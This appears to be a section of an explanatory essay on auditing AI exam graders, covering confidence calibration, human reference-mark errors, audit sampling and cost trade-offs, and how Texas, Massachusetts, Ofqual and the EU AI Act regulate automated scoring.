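If a grader were reliably less confident when it was wrong, the school could send the grader's least confident marks to teachers and worry less about the rest. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* measured this with AUC, the chance that a grader is more confident in a right mark than in a wrong one. A coin flip would score 0.5. The model with the best-calibrated stated confidence averaged only 0.67 across three datasets. Graders were also highly confident most of the time, with 86% of the values across two of the confidence measures above 0.8. Corsi and colleagues found their models' stated confidence uninformative and left it out of their analysis.

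Studies differ on which confidence measure is best. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* found that stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy than *self-consistency*, the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same mark. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* found the opposite on one of the same datasets. The two studies used different models, and the second adjusted each measure beforehand using several hundred human marks, so the results don't directly conflict.

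The combined measure that raised accuracy from 70% to 90% also needed those human marks, which were a random sample of the dataset it was tested on, so it could perform worse on a new exam. All this is a reason to audit the answers the grader keeps, including those it grades with high confidence.

### Errors in the human marks

The people who mark the audit also make mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 3% of right-or-wrong marks wrong, and her errors have nothing to do with the grader's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a grader with a true accuracy of 98%, this happens with probability

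0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1%.

The grader loses almost three points because of the teacher's mistakes. Under the rule that allows one error in 50, it passes 29% of the time with the teacher's marks, but would pass 74% of the time with perfect human marks.

If the school knows the human error rate e, it can reverse the calculation. With a measured accuracy of A, the true accuracy is

(A − e) / (1 − 2e).

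If a teacher grades 3% of answers incorrectly, a measured accuracy of 90% corresponds to a true accuracy of 92.6%. A contract that requires 90% agreement with a single teacher is therefore stricter than one that requires 90% true accuracy.

People may also be more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for the two error rates separately and notes that any uncertainty about them carries over into the result. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two corrections for cases where the older test's error rates are known.

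These corrections can make the estimate worse if the grader and the teacher make the same mistakes. Suppose the grader's true accuracy is 88%, and the teacher's 3% of errors all fall on answers that the grader also gets wrong. They disagree on only 9% of answers, so the grader's measured accuracy is 91% and it appears to meet the floor. The formula for independent errors would then raise the estimate to 93.6%, further from the truth. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes how independent errors in the reference usually make accuracy look too low, while strongly correlated errors make it look too high.

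A faulty model answer is an obvious source of shared errors. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately gave their models false solutions to the school and textbook questions, the average error was 32% of the available marks, compared with 8% when they had the correct solutions. A teacher who marked from the same false solution could easily give the same wrong marks as the grader.

Using a second AI model in place of the teacher is risky for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In Corsi and colleagues' study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they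 were least accurate.

Teachers can adopt the grader's errors if they see its marks first. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, had people label conversations on their own, and their majority label matched the AI judge's 79% of the time. They then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, with its label and reasons shown, and said whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%. Some of the judge's reasons may have been good, but the paper warns against treating the 97% as independent agreement.

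### Double marking and the choice of markers

If two teachers each get 3% of marks wrong independently, they disagree on 5.8% of answers, or about three in an audit of 50. When a third teacher settles those disagreements, less than 0.3% of the final marks are wrong, and the measured accuracy of a grader that is truly 98% accurate is 97.7%. The school can also roughly estimate its teachers' error rate from the disagreements. But double marking doesn't remove errors that both teachers share, such as those from a faulty model answer, so someone has to check the model answers as well.

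For marks on a scale, two human marks allow a fairer comparison. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* takes the average distance between the grader's mark and each human mark, then subtracts the distance between the two human marks. The result for the best grader on the first exam was −0.54 marks out of 35, so its marks were closer to the human marks than those were to each other. That makes it more consistent than another human marker, though not necessarily more correct.

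How much people agree on a grade depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators compared 1,994 factual answers with reference answers. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.80), and 27 of the 54 AI judges tested agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Law exams are much harder to mark consistently. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average. A 90% accuracy floor means little for such exams, because the "right" mark depends on who grades them.

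The choice of markers can decide whether a grader looks useful. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, and its correlation with five crowdworkers was at most 0.07. Each group's average ratings were reliable, so random mistakes don't explain the gap. The groups seem to have applied different standards. A school should therefore have its audit marked by the people whose standards the exam is meant to follow, and a contract should name them.

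### An audit for one exam

Most of this dispute disappears if the school audits the exam it wants to know about. It could proceed as follows.

1. A teacher checks the model answers against a few students' answers.
2. The school fixes the model, the prompt and the confidence threshold, and the grader marks the exam. It keeps 124 of the 200 answers and defers the rest.
3. The school draws 50 of the 124 automated marks at random.
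4. Two teachers mark those 50 answers without seeing the grader's marks or each other's, and a third settles any disagreements.
5. If the grader made at most two errors, the school accepts the other 74 marks. Otherwise, teachers mark those too.

If 13 or more of the 124 marks are wrong, the grader's accuracy is below 90% and it passes the audit at most 4.6% of the time. If six are wrong, its accuracy is 95% and it passes 54% of the time. The rule can allow two errors instead of one because the audit covers 40% of the automated marks.

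This design provides both the random sample needed for confidence bounds and the fresh evidence needed for renewal. It does not require assumptions about clustering, past exams or a link between easy and difficult answers. It still depends on the human marks, so repeating it for every exam would not expose an error that the grader and all the teachers share.

To skip the audit on some exams, the school would need audit results from many others to show how much accuracy varies between exams. Even if accuracy across exams follows a bell curve and every audit measures it perfectly, the standard deviation calculated from five exams could plausibly be only about a third of the true one.

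## Is a stricter target worth the human marking it costs?

The one-exam audit protects students well, but on a small exam it may not save any work. Teachers mark the 76 deferred answers, mark the 50 audited answers twice, and settle about three disagreements, for a total of 179 marks. If the grader fails the audit, they mark another 74 answers. A grader with a true accuracy of 95% passes 54% of the time, so the average is about 213 marks, compared with 200 for marking the whole exam once by hand. An exam ten times as long would need about 1,400 marks instead of 2,000, even with 200 audited answers, because the audit doesn't have to grow in proportion to the exam.

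A stricter accuracy target makes the grader defer more answers to teachers. With the strictest floors in Schneider and colleagues' study, the school's teachers would mark almost 180 of the 200 answers instead of 76. A stricter audit also adds marking, because it rejects more good graders and each rejection sends all the remaining answers back to the teachers. Whether the extra marking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a shortfall does, and that harm falls on people other than the teachers doing the marking.

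### The break-even risk

Suppose it costs $1,000 to have people check a whole exam. If the exam's marks fall below the accuracy floor, the harm is worth $20,000, from appeals, re-marking and students who end up in the wrong class. With a shortfall risk of r, trusting the grader costs r × $20,000 on average. Full checking pays when

r × 20,000 > 1,000, or r > 1,000/20,000 = 5%.

The r in this rule is the probability that the unchecked marks are below the floor, given what the school knows about its grader. It differs from the 3.8% chance that a 95% accurate grader fails an audit of 50, which assumes the grader is good. After an audit of 50 answers, checking the remaining 150 costs $750, which lowers the break-even risk to 3.75%. Under a uniform prior, r is 4.0% after one error in 50, which is below the original break-even risk but slightly above the new one. After two errors it is 12%, which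 is above both. With one error, r is so close to the new break-even risk that the school could reasonably either accept the marks or check the rest.

The $20,000 figure for the harm is a guess. If the harm could be anywhere between $10,000 and $40,000, the break-even risk is between 10% and 2.5%. People who can't name a figure can infer one from the level of risk at which they would still insist on full checking. A school that insists on it at a risk of 1% is valuing a shortfall at $100,000 or more.

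The school's break-even risk also depends on whose costs it counts. If it leaves out the $16,000 that its students bear and counts only the complaints and re-marking that it would pay for itself, say $4,000, its break-even risk is 25%.

### Human mistakes and unequal harm

Full checking helps only if people mark more accurately than the grader. If full checking would prevent 80% of shortfalls instead of all of them, the break-even risk rises from 5% to 6.25%.

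The rule also treats 89% accuracy as a disaster and 90% as harmless. Counting the harm from each wrong mark avoids this. Suppose a human mark costs $5, wrongly passing an answer does $50 of harm, and wrongly failing one does $100. A teacher should mark an answer if the grader's "correct" has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, or if its "incorrect" has more than a 5% chance. If the teacher also gets 2% of answers wrong, these limits rise to about 14% and 6%. The first limit rises more because the teacher's mistakes on answers the grader passed would mostly fail good answers, the more harmful error.

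The first pair of limits resembles the 90% and 95% floors that Schneider and colleagues used, but those floors apply to average accuracy. A group of marks that is 90% accurate on average includes some that are much less certain, and by this calculation a teacher should mark those answers. But the school can apply the limits to single answers only if the grader's confidence is well calibrated, and for many graders it isn't.

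### What an audit is worth

An audit is usually cheaper than either trusting the grader or checking everything. Suppose nine in ten graders are 95% accurate, the rest are 85% accurate, and the school doesn't know which kind it has. Each human mark costs $5, and a shortfall still costs $20,000.

| Plan | Average cost of marking | Average cost of shortfalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the grader | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
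| Check everything | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Audit 50, allow five errors | $334 | $439 | $773 |
| Audit 50, allow three errors | $483 | $92 | $575 |
| Audit 50, allow one error | $811 | $6 | $817 |
| Audit 100, allow seven errors | $607 | $24 | $631 |

The one-error rule, which a 95% confidence bound requires, prevents nearly all shortfalls, but it costs more here than the school's original five-error rule because it sends most good graders back to full marking. It would cost less than the five-error rule if more than about 11% of graders were bad. Allowing three errors is better than either, and doubling the audit costs more than it saves.

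These totals assume that bad graders are well below the floor. A grader just under the floor would pass the three-error rule 25% of the time, compared with 4.6% for one with 85% accuracy. A school that suspects its grader is just under the floor, or doesn't know how common bad graders are, has a better reason to use the confidence bound, which doesn't depend on how common they are.

### Responses to a doubtful audit

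With the same costs and beliefs, the cheapest response depends on the number of errors in the first 50 answers.

| Errors in 50 | Chance that the grader is a bad one | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | at most 1.6% | Let the grader continue |
| 4 to 6 | 5% to 38% | Audit another 50, and continue if there are at most seven errors in all 100 |
| 7 or more | at least 67% | Mark everything by hand |

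If the first audit finds four errors, for example, trusting the grader would cost about $1,020 on average and marking the rest by hand would cost $750. Auditing another 50 answers would cost about $435, including the cost of whatever is done next. At seven errors, a second audit and full marking cost almost the same. Adding the second audit lowers the average cost of the whole plan from $575 to about $520.

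If the errors follow a pattern, the school may be able to keep the grader. If most errors are among the less confident marks, the school can raise the target so that the grader defers more answers. If most come from one question, teachers can mark that question and leave the rest to the grader. Suppose the exam has five questions with 40 answers each, and the audit has already covered ten answers to each question. Marking the remaining answers to one question costs $150, compared with $750 for all five. Both responses use the audit to decide which marks to keep, so the school needs a fresh sample to measure their accuracy.

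The school should write down how it will respond to the audit results before the audit begins. A teacher who sees five errors when results are due on Friday can easily find a reason to excuse two of them as borderline. If this happens every time, the three-error rule becomes a five-error rule, and a grader with 85% accuracy passes 22% of the time instead of 4.6%. Someone who dislikes the grader can also keep sampling until it fails. As Deng's fraud simulations showed, the plan also needs enough markers for the worst case, because the school can't carry out full checking without them.

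### What exam bodies do

#### Texas

Texas publishes numerical standards for its automated engine. The Texas Education Agency flags a question as performing poorly in any of these cases:

- The engine's exact agreement with the final human score is more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people.
- Its quadratic weighted kappa is more than 0.10 below the figure for two people.
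- Its average score differs from the human average by more than 0.15 standard deviations.

For total essay scores, which have no comparable figure for two people, the engine must reach a kappa of at least 0.7 and meet the same limit on average scores. All 24 questions met the standards in spring 2024.

The first two standards are relative to human agreement, so a question that people mark inconsistently gets a lower floor. They are also looser than the Texas Education Agency's public description in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), which says that the engine has to agree with people as often as people agree with each other. The standards have no margin for sampling error, but Texas hardly needs one, since its random sample had at least 30,000 responses to each question. Sampling error would be a serious problem for a school that used the same standards to audit 50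 responses.

At least a quarter of responses go to human scorers, who don't see the engine's score, and the human score is final. These responses include the random sample, the low-confidence responses, and those with unusual features, such as words that are new to the engine. The low-confidence group made up 16% of all responses in 2024, because two successive versions of the engine each flagged the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence. However, the engine automatically gives zero, without human scoring, to essays of eight words or fewer, which made up almost 10% of third-grade essays. Only humans score tests in Spanish.

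Texas has recently added human marking for students who are one point short of the next performance level. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* requires free, automatic rescoring of their writing section. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that the rescoring is done by hand and that the law requires it from the 2027–28 school year, though the agency started with the December 2025 tests. The rule doesn't cover students just above a boundary, so in effect it treats a mark that is too low as worse than one that is too high.

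#### Massachusetts

In 2025, an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS). According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some of her school's scores looked wrong. An assistant superintendent re-marked one essay that had received zero out of seven and gave it six. The state blamed a temporary technical fault, and its contractor rescored the affected essays.

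People were already checking 10% of the essays. If those were a random sample, they should have included about 140 of the badly scored essays. But that is fewer than one in 500 of those checked, and ordinary disagreement between markers could easily hide it. Overall accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points, so no plausible accuracy floor, however strict, would catch such a fault. A rule requiring someone to investigate every very large difference between a human and an automated score might catch it.

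The assistant superintendent suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, which the Massachusetts education department (DESE) updated after the error, keeps the 10% check for grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. The page mentions "quality metrics" but gives no minimum. The department's guidance on its revised tests describes a mix of human and automated scoring for shorter extended responses as well.

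#### England and the European Union

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not allow an AI grader to work alone on the qualifications it regulates, however accurate the grader is. Its *Principles of AI use in marking* repeats that AI may not be the sole mechanism for deciding a student's mark. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces this rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person", and applies it even when a school or college does the marking. Ofqual (2024) updated its policy paper on AI in July 2026 and now emphasises innovation and growth, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes its statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The school's plan to accept 74 marks that no person has checked would therefore seem to break the rules for a regulated qualification,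 even after a perfect audit.

The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, with some exceptions for systems that don't materially influence decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it, and design the system so that people can oversee it, but the Act does not require a person to check every mark. These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date.

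| Rule | Numerical floor | Amount of human marking | Tolerated shortfall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes, mostly relative to human agreement | At least 25% of responses, including a random 10% | None stated |
| Massachusetts | None stated | 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8, all in grade 10 | None stated |
| Ofqual | None | AI can't be the sole marker | None stated |
| EU AI Act | None, only "appropriate" accuracy | None stated | None stated |

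None of them specifies how likely a shortfall may be. Texas's rule comes closest to the school's accuracy floor, but a parent could not learn from it how often a question that passes is below the standard.

### Should a person check every mark?

In Texas, human marking costs millions of dollars, and test scores can have serious consequences for schools. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 the following year. The Austin Chronicle reports a larger drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. Both attribute their figures to the agency, and it isn't clear why they differ. The Chronicle also reports that the state took over four school districts because of low scores on these tests.

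The engine alone scored about 7 million reading and language arts responses in spring 2024, so Texas saved at most about $1.40 on each, and less if the total saving includes other subjects. At the largest gap the state tolerates, the engine would disagree with the final human score on 5.25 more short answers in 100 than a second person would. By the break-even rule, human scoring would then be worth its cost if each extra disagreement did more than roughly $27 of harm. The engine's actual gap may be much smaller, and in some disagreements the person is wrong. But wrongly losing one point would do far more than $27 of harm to a student whose graduation depends on it.

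Some people would rule out automated scoring whatever the calculation shows. In Texas, Garcia Hernandez's *H.B. No. 148* proposed a complete ban on using AI to score written answers in state tests. Another Texas bill would have given parents a free human rescore if their child failed a test that a machine had helped to score. The argument for a ban is partly that a person can explain a mark and take responsibility for it. Ofqual's working paper says that policy has to consider ethics, social effects and the validity of the assessment as well as the technology. A better audit doesn't answer a student who objects to having no human reader, because that objection isn't about the error rate.

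Sapkota and Murshed recommend that an instructor approve the marks an AI system proposes, helped by a second AI check that compares answers and flags inconsistent ones. Their systems were wrong by at least eight marks per exam on average. Errors that large easily justify checking every mark, almost however long it takes.

People on the other side compare the grader with the markers it would replace. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that exam bodies already use double marking and moderation because human markers get tired, apply standards inconsistently, and drift over time. The association represents the industry that sells such systems, but it is right about human markers.

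Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared language models with people at grading essays and specialist biology answers. Their best grader, which was given the whole marking rubric in one prompt, did as well as non-expert human graders, and better in some cases. It took less than a thousandth of the time and money. They recommend using such graders to replace or assist non-experts in large AI evaluations, but their human comparison was a small pilot, and they advise checking a grader against experts before using it. Trained exam markers should be harder to match than these non-experts.

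Full human marking would not prevent every scoring error. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit after experts reviewed short typed answers in the state tests. Five districts and nine campuses got higher ratings as a result. The errors came from scoring rules that did not cover every acceptable answer, such as "ferst" for "first". The AI engine had not scored any of these answers.

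Letting people appeal takes less human marking than checking everything, but it helps only those who notice a problem. Dallas sent thousands of state tests for rescoring, and Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores went up. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing to passing, which can spare a student a remedial class. These figures don't measure the engine's error rate, because a district has good reason to send the tests most likely to improve. Under the agency's 2023 rules, a district paid for a rescore unless the score changed, which discourages districts with less money from asking. Appeals also miss marks that are too high, since nobody has a reason to complain about them.

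The comparison with human markers makes a good case for automation when a wrong mark is easy to correct, as in a practice test. The case is much weaker when one mark can decide whether a student passes, because automation still saves only a dollar or so on that answer, while the harm may be thousands of times larger. Under a stricter accuracy target, a person marks the answers that are hardest for the grader, whether or not those marks matter. Texas's automatic rescoring also selects answers by their consequences, and a school could do the same by having a teacher mark every answer of any student within a point or two of failing. The teacher should mark them without seeing the grader's marks, since people who see an AI judge's verdict first tend to agree with it.
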